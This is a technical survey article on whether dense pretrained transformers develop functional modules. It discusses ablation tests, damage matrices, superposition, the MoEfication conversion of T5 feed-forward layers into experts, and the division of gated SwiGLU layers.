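# Emergent functional modularity in dense pretrained transformers

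## What counts as a module in a dense transformer, and how it is tested

The transformer is the neural network design behind most current language models. It cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers), and passes the vectors through a stack of layers to predict a token. In each layer, attention moves information from one token to another, and then a feed-forward layer processes each token separately through a wide set of hidden neurons. A dense model uses all its parameters on every token, and nothing in its design assigns some neurons to French and others to arithmetic.

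Training might produce groups of neurons that each carry out one function and can fail without disrupting the others, even though nobody designed them. This possibility is called emergent functional modularity. If such groups exist, people can study the neurons behind arithmetic without understanding the rest of the model, remove an unwanted ability while keeping the others, or check one component at a time. *Are Neural Nets Modular?* (Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber, 2020) adds that when separate weights carry separate functions, a network can learn something new without losing what it had, because changing one set of weights does not disturb the other.

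### The feed-forward layer as a sum over neurons

A neuron $i$ in a feed-forward layer has a read vector $w_i$ and a write vector $c_i$. Given a token's vector $x$, the neuron's activation is a single number, $a_i(x) = \phi(w_i \cdot x)$, where $\phi$ is a simple nonlinear function such as one that replaces negative values with zero. The neuron then adds its write vector, scaled by that number, to the layer's output. With $m$ neurons,

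$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} a_i(x)\, c_i .$$

Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2023) use this form without some constant terms in *Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers*, and Oskin (2026) also uses it in *Through the Looking Glass*. Oskin's main model follows the design of GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. It uses vectors of 768 numbers and has twelve layers of 3,072 neurons, for a total of 36,864 neurons. Many recent models compute the activation as a product of two terms, but the activation is still one number that multiplies one write vector.

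The order of a sum does not matter, and neither does its bracketing. Sort the neurons into groups $G_1, \dots, G_k$ in any way at all, and

$$\text{FFN}(x) = \sum_{g=1}^{k} \; \sum_{i \in G_g} a_i(x)\, c_i$$

gives exactly the same output. Zhang and colleagues relied on this when they sorted the neurons of T5, a Google language model, into "experts" using MoEfication, an earlier method for dividing trained layers: the grouped T5 is identical to the original. A random sorting would have been identical too. That someone can write a dense layer as a set of experts is therefore no evidence of modules.

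In a mixture-of-experts (MoE) layer, by contrast, the grouping of neurons does affect the output. The layer computes $\sum_e r_e(x)\, E_e(x)$, where each expert $E_e$ is a small feed-forward network and the router sets the weight $r_e(x)$ to zero for all but a few experts. A neuron moved to another expert would run on different tokens. The design still fixes only which neurons run together, and their function has to be measured. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) selected the individual neurons that mattered most for each subject domain in six MoE models. At all four selection rates, the selected sets overlapped more between samples from the same domain than between samples from different domains.

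### Five claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments for modules in dense models draw on five claims of increasing strength:

1. Only a small share of neurons is substantially active on a given token (activation sparsity).
2. Single neurons respond more to one kind of input than to others (selectivity).
3. Selective neurons fall into groups whose members are active on the same inputs (co-activation).
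4. A group is necessary for a function: ablating it, which means removing its neurons' contribution, impairs the function more than ablating equally many random neurons does.
5. Two functions are causally separable: for each there is an ablation that impairs it and spares the other.

Sparse activation alone does not separate a model's functions into modules. For example, a layer might activate only 20 of its 1,000 neurons on each token, with the token's first letter determining which 20. French and arithmetic would then use the same neurons, so no ablation could disable one without impairing the other.

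Selectivity is not much better as evidence of a module. A neuron might fire ten times as strongly on French as on English, yet removing it would have little effect if its write vector is close to zero or other neurons write the same thing. A search for selective neurons could also miss a neuron that fires equally on both languages but writes something that matters only for French text. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee, 2026) reports a related gap in real models. A simple classifier could identify a question's academic subject from the activations with over 85% accuracy, but ablation revealed no clean set of neurons for any subject.

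Suppose a group of fifty neurons fires together on arithmetic and program code and on nothing else. Any clustering method would find the group, and ablating it would make the model fail at both skills. The group is therefore real and necessary for arithmetic, but it does not separate arithmetic from code.

The last example shows that a group can be necessary without being separable. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how much these two properties can differ. They used two automatic scoring methods to find "circuits", small sets of parts responsible for a task, for six tasks in five models. When the parts were whole attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, mostly the same ones recurred across examples, and for most tasks ablating them did more harm than ablating a matched random set. But ablating another task's circuit did nearly as much harm, with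 a difference in accuracy of 0.7 percentage points under the first scoring method and 5.4 under the second. Circuits made of single neurons were far more specific to their task, with differences of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they were unstable across examples. Under the first method, neurons that recurred in at least half the examples made up a median of only 3.9% of each example's circuit. A set of neurons can therefore be specific to a task on average and still poorly describe how the model handles any one example.

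### The damage matrix

The test for separability, which neuroscientists call double dissociation, comes from the study of brain injury. For example, damage to one region impairs speech but spares vision, and damage to another does the reverse. The first result alone could mean that speech is simply more fragile, but the second rules that out. Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, call double dissociation the gold standard for modularity and selectivity a proxy that researchers often use instead.

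For a language model the results go into a damage matrix, with a row for each ablated group and a column for each function. Armstrong and colleagues define each entry as a difference:

$$\Delta_{A \to f} = \text{loss on } f \text{ after ablating } A \;-\; \text{loss on } f \text{ after ablating as many random neurons.}$$

"Loss" here measures error. If the functions are separable, the diagonal entries, which pair each group with its own function, are large, and the other entries are near zero.

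Suppose the neurons in group A respond most to French and those in group B respond most to arithmetic. Each row of the table below is a flattened two-by-two matrix. The numbers are invented and show percentage points of accuracy lost, first on French and then on arithmetic.

| Outcome | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate random neurons | A minus random | B minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double dissociation | 34 / 5 | 5 / 29 | 4 / 4 | 30 / 1 | 1 / 25 |
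| One-way damage | 34 / 5 | 28 / 29 | 4 / 4 | 30 / 1 | 24 / 25 |
| Shared machinery | 30 / 29 | 31 / 30 | 4 / 4 | 26 / 25 | 27 / 26 |
| General damage | 30 / 29 | 31 / 30 | 29 / 30 | 1 / −1 | 2 / 0 |

Only the double dissociation supports separability. When the damage is one-way, French may depend on the arithmetic neurons, or the French test may fail under damage that the arithmetic test tolerates, and the matrix does not distinguish between these explanations. Shared machinery and general damage produce the same raw numbers, but the random baseline distinguishes them by showing that, in the last line, any ablation of that size would have severely impaired the model.

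Ablating random units, the baseline, can produce most of the effect seen when ablating selected units. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) ablated the 1% of units most responsive to grammar, and performance on grammar tests fell by 7.88% on average. Ablating random units reduced performance by 5.82%, about two points less.

Subtracting the effect of ablating random neurons also weakens an apparent double dissociation reported by Ait Hou and Hwa (2026). *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* tests 53 words with two senses, such as "bank" (a lender or the side of a river), by ablating 142 GPT-2 neurons selective for one sense or the other and measuring perplexity, which rises as a model predicts text worse. Ablating the neurons for sense A raised perplexity by 0.55 on sense A and lowered it by 0.10 on sense B. Ablating those for sense B raised it by 0.10 on A and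 2.62 on B. Ablating random neurons *lowered* perplexity by 0.64 on A and 0.32 on B. Net of this baseline, ablating sense A's neurons raises perplexity by 1.19 on A and 0.22 on B, while ablating sense B's neurons raises it by 0.74 on A and 2.94 on B. Each set of neurons still affects its own sense most, but sense B's neurons now do more than half as much harm to sense A as sense A's own neurons do. The random baseline's 0.64 change on sense A is also larger than the 0.55 effect of ablating sense A's neurons, a sign that the experiment needs many random draws.

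The random neurons used for comparison must match the group in more than number. Li and Subramani also matched the types of component. Armstrong and colleagues excluded the 0.1% of neurons with the highest average activity. Removing these neurons from the model harms performance in every domain, so any group that happened to include a few would look important for everything.

A matrix also needs a separate score for each function. *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes* (2026) compared a dense model, OLMo, with a mixture-of-experts relative, OLMoE, after ablating units linked to two language disorders, Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia. Random ablations left scores on a clinical language test in the healthy range. In the dense model, the two targeted ablations lowered the score along converging curves, while in OLMoE the Wernicke ablation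 lowered it faster. This fits the idea that the dense model shares more of its components across functions, but a single overall score cannot show which ability failed.

### Three kinds of ablation

To remove a neuron's contribution, researchers replace its activation with another value. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation over a set of reference inputs, and resample ablation uses its activation on another input, chosen at random.

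The choice of replacement value matters because the replacement can itself do harm. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two sources of harm. Deletion removes information about the current input, while spoofing gives later layers false information, either by imitating a different input or by creating a combination of activations that never arose in training. Only deletion reflects what the component contributed. To estimate its effect, they searched for the constant replacement that did the least harm. On a task in which GPT-2 small must complete a sentence with the right person's name, the harm from this constant was, for the median component, 11.1% of the harm from zero ablation, 17.7% of the harm from resampling and 33.0% of the harm from mean ablation. For that component, most of the damage measured by these three methods therefore came from the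 replacement. Their components were attention heads and whole feed-forward layers, so the share may differ for small groups of neurons.

A neuron whose activation always lies between 1.9 and 2.1 carries almost no information, but later layers may rely on its steady value of about 2. Zero ablation removes that value and makes the neuron look essential, while mean ablation barely changes the activation. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) states the general rule for attention heads, which is that zero ablation removes both a head's average output and the variation around it, while mean ablation removes only the variation.

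Setting a neuron's activation to zero can also understate its importance. If a neuron's activation is near 0 on English text and near −0.2 on every other language, zeroing it has almost no effect on English, even if the model depends heavily on the difference. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) instead replaces a language neuron's activation with its average over the other languages, which would move this neuron to about −0.2 on English text.

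How often the choice between zero ablation and mean ablation changes a result depends on the model. In the study of grammar units, the damage from the two methods correlated at 0.988 or higher in five of seven models, whose average activations were close to zero. The correlation was 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, where average activations are often far from zero.

### Neurons with several functions

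All these tests assume that each neuron belongs to one function, but many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more features (properties of the input, such as being in French) than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction that combines many neurons.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated the effect in a tiny network trained to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Overlapping directions interfere with each other, but rare features seldom occur together,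 so the interference does little harm. The same paper explains that neurons are a sensible place to look because the function $\phi$ acts on each one separately, which somewhat favors aligning features with single neurons but doesn't guarantee it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a recent review, reports that many of the directions researchers have found inside models are considerably closer to having a single meaning than individual neurons are.

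A neuron that helps with both French and arithmetic complicates each step of the testing. It is only moderately selective for either, so a threshold excludes it. A clustering method has to put it in one group even though it belongs in two. Ablating it harms both functions, and sparing it leaves part of each intact. Random sets of neurons will also contain parts of every function, which raises the baseline and shrinks the net effect. A flat damage matrix could then mean either that the two functions share a computation or that they are separate but lie along directions that cross the same neurons. Saha and colleagues therefore also ablate subspaces, which are sets of directions that may cut across many neurons.

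Many neurons that seem to combine unrelated concepts are responding to a word form those concepts share. Across nine models of 110 million to 70 billion parameters, Ait Hou and Hwa found more overlap in neuron activity between two meanings of the same word than between two words with the same meaning.

### Earlier work on smaller networks

Before anyone ran these tests on large language models, Csordás and colleagues asked whether modules emerge in small networks. They worked with individual weights because two functions can use the same neuron through different weights. After training a network, they froze its weights and learned a mask for one function at a time. The mask switches each weight on or off, and its training penalizes every weight left on. The remaining weights form a subnetwork that can perform the function. Inverting the mask removes only those weights and shows what the network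 can do without them.

In one experiment by Csordás and colleagues, a network added two pairs of numbers, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A single adder could have handled both. In an LSTM, a network that processes its input over several steps, deleting the weights for the first pair left accuracy at 2% on that pair and 100% on the other; deleting the weights for the second left 2% on that pair and 99% on the first. This is a double dissociation between two copies of the same function. When a network instead added or multiplied numbers through the same inputs and outputs, the two operations shared many weights in the first and last layers and fewer in between. Csordás and colleagues concluded that networks do specialize but fail to reuse parts where it would make sense, and that sharing depends more on where information enters and leaves than on what the network does with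 it. The same applies to groups of neurons for different languages, since languages also largely use different tokens.

They found similar duplication in an LSTM and a small transformer that translated commands such as "jump twice" into moves. Masks learned on a restricted set of commands removed weights that the network needed for other combinations of the same words, which suggests that it had stored particular combinations alongside any general rule. In image classifiers, removing the weights that only one class needed sharply reduced accuracy on that class and hardly affected the others. However, choosing which weights to keep is itself a form of training, so a mask in any of these experiments may assemble a solution that the intact network does not use. Inverted masks, which remove the selected weights, are better evidence because they test what the network can no longer do without them.

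In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) looked for groups of neurons before looking for their functions. They represented each image-recognition network as a graph, linking neurons by the strength of their weights or the correlation between their activations, and used a standard algorithm to divide the graph into clusters. They then ablated each cluster, one layer at a time, and compared the damage with that from ablating 19 random groups of the same size in the same layer.

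More clusters than chance would predict ranked among the most damaging to ablate, but in ResNet18, a common image classifier, ablating the typical cluster did slightly less harm than ablating the average random group. The neurons in a cluster tended to respond to common visual features, since a single artificial image could often excite them all together more strongly than it could a random group. But ablating a cluster seldom hurt some image classes much more than others, and in many networks the damage was spread more evenly than after random ablation. Csordás and colleagues had found class-specific weights in the same kind of network by starting from the classes, whereas clusters derived from a network's wiring need not match the categories a researcher chooses.

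## MoEfication: dividing T5's feed-forward layers into experts

Hod, Filan and colleagues had searched image classifiers for groups of neurons. In *MoEfication*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2021) searched pretrained language models. They started with T5-Large, a 700-million-parameter version of Google's T5, which they fine-tuned (trained further) on a single task. On 90% of inputs, fewer than 5% of its feed-forward neurons were active. Activity in the human brain is also sparse, and the brain has specialized regions, so they asked whether T5's layers have specialized regions too.

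Their method, MoEfication, divides a trained feed-forward layer into small experts and adds a router that picks a few of them for each input. They argued that if the model still answers correctly with a fifth of the experts running, the layer was already a mixture of experts before it was divided. That conclusion needs a control, because in a layer where most neurons output zero, a router can skip many of them harmlessly however they are grouped.

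### Activation sparsity in ReLU models

T5's neurons use ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, and a neuron at zero adds nothing to the layer's output. Before fine-tuning, the average share of active neurons fell with model size, from 4.18% in T5-Small (60 million parameters) to 1.52% in T5-XLarge (3 billion). Fine-tuning raised the share in most cases, for example to 2.46% in T5-XLarge on a sentiment task. Zhang and colleagues suggest that several neurons start to learn the same task-specific pattern during fine-tuning.

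The sparsity comes from training. *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon* (Li, You and colleagues, 2022) tracked T5-Base (200 million parameters) from its random starting weights. At first about half of all activations were above zero, since random weights produce positive and negative values equally often. By the end of training the average was 2.7%, with individual layers between 1.1% and 12.0%. In the first layer of a trained T5, every neuron fired on some tokens, but 93.5% of neurons fired on fewer than 10% of tokens, so different tokens use different neurons. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' finding on the sentiment task that permanently deleting T5-Large's smallest weights badly degraded its performance, while choosing neurons afresh for each input did not.

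A network can become sparse even when its training data contain nothing to specialize in. Li and colleagues trained image transformers on photographs with random labels and, separately, on images made of random pixels. In both cases, fewer than 10% of the neurons in each layer were active. When they paired random images with random labels and never repeated a pair, the share of active neurons in some middle layers was between 10% and 20%, still far below the 50% at the start of training.

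They traced the effect to the first steps of training. Take a simplified network whose output is the sum $\sum_j a_j c_j$, where $a_j$ is a neuron's activation and $c_j$ its write vector, and let $y$ be the target. The derivative of half the squared error with respect to one active neuron's activation $a_i$ is

$$c_i \cdot \Big(\sum_j a_j c_j - y\Big).$$

At the start of training, the write vectors are random, average zero, and are unrelated to one another or to the target. Every term except $a_i \lVert c_i \rVert^2$ therefore averages to zero. That term is positive for active neurons, and training moves activations against the derivative, so on average training lowers the activation of every active neuron. A random write vector adds noise to the output, and lowering the neuron's activation reduces that noise. This argument applies only to the beginning of training, before the write vectors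 have learned anything about the targets.

Recent models with ReLU-type functions behave the same way. Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *BitSparse*, measured 92.7% zeros in the feed-forward layers of Nemotron-H, an 8-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that squares the output of ReLU. In a much smaller model, Modded-NanoGPT, the share of zeros rose from 50% to 82% during training. Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in which an average of 911 of each layer's 5,632 neurons were active. A mild penalty on activations during training cut that to fewer than 30, with almost no loss of accuracy on their tests.

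Most current language models use smoother activation functions that almost never output an exact zero. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured what share of these models' activations they could set to zero, starting with the smallest, before performance fell by more than 1%. That share tended to grow with model size.

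### From co-activation scores to equal experts

To build the experts, Zhang and colleagues ran the task's training examples through the model and scored every pair of neurons in a layer. With ReLU, their score for neurons $n$ and $m$ comes to

$$\text{co-activation}(n, m) = \sum_x a_n(x)\, a_m(x),$$

summed over the inputs $x$. An input adds to the score only if both neurons fire on it, and adds more the more strongly they fire. The scores define a graph in which neurons are points and each score is the strength of a connection.

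A standard partitioning algorithm then divides the graph into equal groups, keeping the total connection strength between them as low as possible. It first shrinks the graph by merging strongly connected neurons into "super nodes". Next it splits the smaller graph in two, swaps nodes between the halves as long as this reduces the connection strength between them, and repeats the split until it has enough groups. Finally, it unpacks the super nodes and swaps individual neurons to improve the grouping.

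Every expert has 32 neurons, so the 4,096 neurons in each T5-Large feed-forward layer make 128 experts. The size and number of experts are design choices rather than findings about T5. Equal sizes suit parallel hardware, and 32 was a compromise between larger experts, which include more inactive neurons, and smaller ones, which require more computation for routing.

A layer of six neurons shows how the division works. Suppose every active neuron has an activation of 1, so that a score simply counts shared tokens. Over eight tokens, the sets of active neurons are {1, 4, 5} twice, and {1, 4}, {4, 5}, {2, 3, 6}, {2, 3}, {3, 6} and {2, 5, 6} once each. The scores are:

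| Neuron | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | – | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| **2** | 0 | – | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| **3** | 0 | 2 | – | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| **4** | 3 | 0 | 0 | – | 3 | 0 |
| **5** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | – | 1 |
| **6** | 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 | – |

The scores add up to 16, counting each pair once. Splitting the neurons in numerical order, into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, puts pairs with a total score of 10 in different groups. Swapping neurons 1 and 6 gives {2, 3, 6} and {1, 4, 5} and reduces that total to 2, all of it from the token on which neuron 5 fired with neurons 2 and 6. Every other division into two groups of three leaves a total of at least 9.

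If the layer runs only one expert per token, always the one with more active neurons, the co-activation experts capture 19 of the 20 neuron firings over the eight tokens. The experts in numerical order capture 14. Even a division that ignores co-activation therefore keeps 70% of the activity while running half the layer.

In the real graphs, the division cut less than 0.1% of connections in every decoder layer of T5-Large on the sentiment task. (T5's encoder reads the input, and its decoder writes the answer.) A random division into 128 equal groups would cut about 99%. However, the decoder writes only a one-word label on that task, so the same few neurons may account for most of its graph.

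The alternative method needs no text. It clusters the neurons' read vectors with balanced k-means, which assigns each vector to one of $k$ centers, moves each center to the average of its vectors, and repeats, while keeping the clusters equal in size. The reasoning is that a neuron fires when its read vector matches the input, so neurons with similar read vectors should fire together. *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models* (2023) follows the same reasoning.

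### Three ways to choose experts

For each input, a router gives every expert a score, and the layer runs the experts with the highest scores. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of scoring:

- **Ideal selection** adds up the actual activations in each expert. It saves no computation, since it has to run the whole layer first, but it shows roughly how well a perfect router would do.
- **Similarity selection** averages the read vectors in each expert and compares the average with the input.
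- **A learned router** is a small network that predicts each expert's summed activation from the input. Its training set came from about 500,000 token vectors per layer and took several minutes on one GPU.

Similarity selection can favor a less active expert because it compares $x$ with each expert's average read vector. The product of that vector with $x$ equals the average of the products $w_i \cdot x$, which includes negative values that ReLU would discard. If three neurons receive 6, −4 and −4, their average is negative, yet the expert contributes an activation of 6. An expert whose neurons receive 1, 1 and 1 scores higher but contributes only 3.

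As a baseline, they also represented each expert by the read vector of one of its members, chosen at random.

### How much performance the selected experts keep

The main tests were SST-2 (whether a sentence from a film review is positive), MNLI (whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither) and RACE (multiple-choice questions about a passage). With co-activation experts and the learned router, the T5 models kept over 95% of their original performance while using 10% to 30% of their feed-forward parameters. Larger models needed a smaller share. T5-XLarge kept nearly 98% of its performance on SST-2 and MNLI with 10% of its neurons, while T5-Small needed 30% to 40% for the same result. RACE, the hardest of the three, needed more experts.

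Across ten language tasks, T5-Large lost about 1.5 points on average when it ran only 20% of its neurons. Ideal expert selection reduced the loss to 0.3 points, so most of the loss came from the router's mistakes. Fine-tuning the write vectors of the divided model also reduced the loss to 0.3 points.

Zhang and colleagues also compared MoEfication with training a mixture of experts from the start. The model trained as a mixture used the T5-Small design, with 64 experts per layer and a router that ran half of them, and reached a loss of 3.09. A dense model trained on the same text reached a loss of 2.88, which rose to 3.02 after it was divided into experts.

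BERT-Large, an earlier Google model, uses GeLU, a smoother version of ReLU that turns negative inputs into small activations instead of zeros. Zhang and colleagues replaced GeLU with ReLU and continued pretraining for 400 steps, compared with about 10,000 steps for the original pretraining. After fine-tuning, the converted model scored 93.1 on SST-2 and 84.8 on MNLI, compared with 93.5 and 85.2 for the original. More than 80% of inputs activated under 10% of the converted model's neurons, and selecting 30% to 40% of its neurons recovered 97% of its performance.

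Replacing the activation function with ReLU also works in larger models. In *ReLU Strikes Back* (2023), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues raised the share of activations that are zero from 1% to 94% in Falcon 7B and from 0% to 62% in Llama 7B. After further training on 30 billion tokens, average accuracy on nine tasks was 1.6 points below the original model for Falcon and 1.3 points below for Llama. Llama's feed-forward layers are gated, meaning they compute each activation as a product of two terms. Later methods such as *ExpertWeaver* (2026) divide gated layers directly.

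### Random groups perform almost as well

As a control, Zhang and colleagues use what they call a random split, which keeps the neurons in their original order and cuts each layer into consecutive blocks of 32. Training starts from random weights, so a neuron's position has no meaning and the blocks amount to one random grouping. The table gives T5-Large's accuracy on SST-2 / MNLI / RACE using 20% of its neurons. The undivided model scores 96.2 / 89.5 / 81.3.

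| How the experts are chosen | Random groups | Clustered read vectors | Co-activation groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal selection | 95.9 / 87.3 / 80.0 | 95.5 / 88.8 / 80.9 | 96.3 / 89.1 / 80.8 |
| Learned router | 94.1 / 84.1 / 75.0 | 95.9 / 87.5 / 78.7 | 95.4 / 87.5 / 79.0 |
| Average read vector | 90.3 / 75.9 / 56.7 | 86.7 / 66.3 / 63.6 | 92.2 / 81.4 / 71.0 |
| One member's read vector | 65.9 / 36.3 / 29.2 | 70.6 / 36.4 / 41.8 | 85.3 / 68.5 / 54.7 |

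With ideal selection, random groups keep at least 97% of the original accuracy on all three tasks, so they also pass the 95% threshold that was meant to identify functional partitions. Co-activation groups score only 0.4, 1.8 and 0.8 points higher. The 0.4-point difference, on SST-2, is too small to interpret because it amounts to three or four of the 872 sentences in the development set.

A rough calculation shows why random groups do so well. On MNLI, an average of 2.4% of T5-Large's neurons fire, or about 100 in a layer of 4,096. Running 20% of the layer means running about 820 neurons, eight times as many as are active. If the 100 active neurons fall at random into 128 experts, about 58 experts receive none, and the 26 fullest hold about 55 of the 100. Ideal selection keeps an even larger share of the total activation because it ranks experts by the strength of their activations instead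 of counting neurons. A perfect grouping would fit the same 100 neurons into four experts. Running 20% of the layer with ideal selection is therefore too lenient a test to distinguish a good division from a poor one.

Grouping matters more when the router has to predict which neurons will fire. With the learned router, random groups lose 2.1, 5.4 and 6.3 points relative to the undivided model, while co-activation groups lose 0.8, 2.0 and 2.3. Grouping by co-activation thus removes a little over 60% of the loss on each task. Random groups with a learned router still keep 92% to 98% of the original accuracy. Most of the retained accuracy therefore comes from sparsity and a router that can predict it, and grouping by co-activation adds 1.3 to 4.0 points.

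Co-activation grouping helps more when the router is weaker. Averaged over the three tasks, its advantage over random grouping is 1.0 point with ideal selection, 2.9 with the learned router, 7.2 with the average read vector and 25.7 with one member's read vector. With that last router, random grouping brings accuracy on MNLI and RACE close to chance (33% and 25%), because one neuron is almost useless for predicting the other 31 in a random group, though it is useful in a co-activation group. This is the table's best evidence that some T5 neurons fire together, which is a stronger claim than that few of them fire.

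Experiments on other models also suggest that sparsity is the main factor. In *Exploiting Activation Sparsity with Dense to Dynamic-k Mixture-of-Experts Conversion*, Szatkowski, Wójcik and colleagues (2023) trained versions of GPT-2 to different levels of sparsity and applied MoEfication to them. The sparser versions kept more of their performance. In their own refinement of the method, smaller experts generally did better, until single-neuron experts made the router require too much computation. This is what one would expect if the gains come from running only the active neurons and depend less on how the neurons are grouped. MoEfication failed on Google's Gemma-2B, which they attribute to a few extremely large activations that kept the router from learning to choose experts reliably.

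### Experts in constant use

The router uses some experts much more often than others. In T5-Small on SST-2, with 20% of the experts running for each input, some experts ran on more than 80% of inputs and others on less than 10%. Equal use would have put each at 20%. Zhang and colleagues then sampled 10,000 inputs for each expert in the last encoder layer and measured their similarity. Inputs to the least-used experts formed clear clusters, while inputs to the most-used experts were hardly more similar to one another than to other experts' inputs. They concluded that a layer contains general experts, which work on most inputs, and specific experts, which may serve particular domains or tasks.

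The co-activation score favors this outcome because it does not correct for how often a neuron fires. Suppose there are 1,000 tokens and every nonzero activation is 1. Two unrelated neurons that each fire on half of the tokens will coincide on about 250 of them, for a score of about 250. Two rare neurons that fire only on the same 10 tokens score 10, although they always fire together. The partitioning algorithm therefore gives much more weight to keeping the unrelated pair together. Dividing each score by the number of coincidences expected by chance would reverse the order, giving about 1 for the unrelated pair and 100 for the rare one.

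*LLM in a flash* (2023) ran into this problem in practice. Its method keeps a model's weights in slow storage and loads only the neurons it needs, and one variant stored each neuron next to the neuron it most often fired with. This failed because almost every neuron fired most often with one of the most active neurons, so the system kept loading the same ones.

Activation frequency may also explain an odd result in the table. Grouping neurons by similar read vectors scores 36.4 on MNLI, no better than random grouping, while grouping by co-activation scores 68.5. This is surprising because one member's read vector should represent an expert best when all the members' read vectors are similar. Co-activation grouping may collect the constantly active neurons into a few experts whose read vectors match most inputs, so that even a crude router selects them. Zhang and colleagues did not test this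 explanation. If it is right, part of the benefit of grouping comes from putting together neurons that every input uses, rather than from forming modules with their own functions.

### One task at a time

In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a separate T5 for each dataset, built its co-activation graph from its activations on that dataset's training examples, and trained its routers on the same activations. They did not check whether an expert found in the sentiment model also appears in the reading-comprehension model. It is also hard to observe one ability failing while another remains intact in a model tuned only to judge film reviews.

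They also did not remove any particular expert. The router switches off a different set for each token, so an expert that is off for one word may run for the next. Accuracy under these conditions measures how well the router preserves the layer's output. It cannot show whether any expert is necessary for a function, let alone whether two functions are separable.

Pochinkov, Jones and Rahman (2024), in *Modularity in Transformers*, tested whether such groups at least line up with kinds of text. They grouped the neurons in each layer of Mistral 7B, a language model, into 128 clusters with similar read vectors. They also selected neurons for each of many kinds of text, such as biology or computer code, by comparing average activations on that text with those on a general sample. If the clusters had matched the kinds of text, each selection would have fallen into a few clusters.

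The selected neurons were more concentrated in the trained model than in one with random weights, but less so in the middle layers than in the early and late ones. Pochinkov and colleagues call the match clear but incomplete. Some overlaps between related kinds of text also appeared in the untrained model, so those overlaps cannot be taken as evidence of learned function. In their ablation experiments, they removed the neurons selected for each kind of text but did not test the clusters. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues had already run functional tests on experts in the pretrained T5.

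## Dividing recent gated models, and why a dense layer can resemble a mixture of experts

MoEfication relied on activations that are exactly zero, which the gated layers of most recent language models almost never produce. Researchers have to decide which small activations count as inactive before they can divide these layers into experts.

### Activations that never quite reach zero

The most common gated design is SwiGLU, found in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral according to *Prox* (2026). Each neuron has two read vectors, a gate vector $g_i$ and an "up" vector $u_i$, and its activation is

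$$a_i(x) = \text{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad \text{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}} .$$

Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large negative ones to nearly zero. For example, Swish(3) is 2.86 and Swish(−5) is −0.03. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, *Stochastic activations* (2025) found that 94.8% of activations were exactly zero with ReLU, compared with 0.0002% with Swish.

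MoEfication's co-activation score, which sums the products of two neurons' activations, is also unreliable for SwiGLU layers, because their activations can be positive or negative. If two neurons always fire strongly on the same tokens, but their signs match on half of those tokens and differ on the other half, the products cancel and the score is near zero.

One solution is to rank activations by size. *Analytical FFN-to-MoE Restructuring via Activation Pattern Analysis* (Pei, Zhen and colleagues, 2025) presents CMoE, a conversion method that counts a neuron as active on a token if its activation is among the $K$ largest in the layer by absolute value. With $K = 1000$ in Llama-2-7B, most neurons were active on about 7% of tokens, while some were active on nearly all of them. The layer has 11,008 neurons, so this choice of $K$ fixes the average at 9.1% whatever the model has learned. The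 peak near 7% therefore comes mostly from the ranking, and the informative result is the neurons that are nearly always active.

CMoE groups the neurons that activate most often into a shared expert that runs on every token. It clusters the rest into routed experts, which a router switches on and off. Zhang and colleagues had earlier found similarly active experts in T5.

### How ExpertWeaver builds its experts

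*ExpertWeaver* also separates shared from routed experts, but adjusts the proportion layer by layer. It needs no training. Its calibration data, the text used to observe the neurons, are five examples from each of more than 40 tasks in Flan-v2, a collection that includes translation, summarization and sentiment analysis. For each example, the method averages a neuron's gate value, $\text{Swish}(g_i \cdot x)$, over all tokens. These averages form the neuron's activation profile.

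The method then measures how much each neuron's activity varies between tasks. If $\mu$ is the mean of its average absolute activations on the tasks and $\sigma$ is their standard deviation, the coefficient of variation is

$$\text{CV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu + \epsilon},$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A neuron with averages of 2.0, 2.2, 1.8 and 2.0 on four tasks has a coefficient of 0.07. One with averages of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 1.7 has a coefficient of 1.39. *ExpertWeaver* calls a neuron specialized if its coefficient exceeds 0.6.

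Coefficients were low in the first and last layers, while the middle layers contained many highly specialized neurons. The coefficient is an imperfect measure of selectivity because dividing by the mean discards how strongly a neuron fires. Averages of 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.017 also give a coefficient of about 1.39, although such a neuron might contribute almost nothing to the layer's output.

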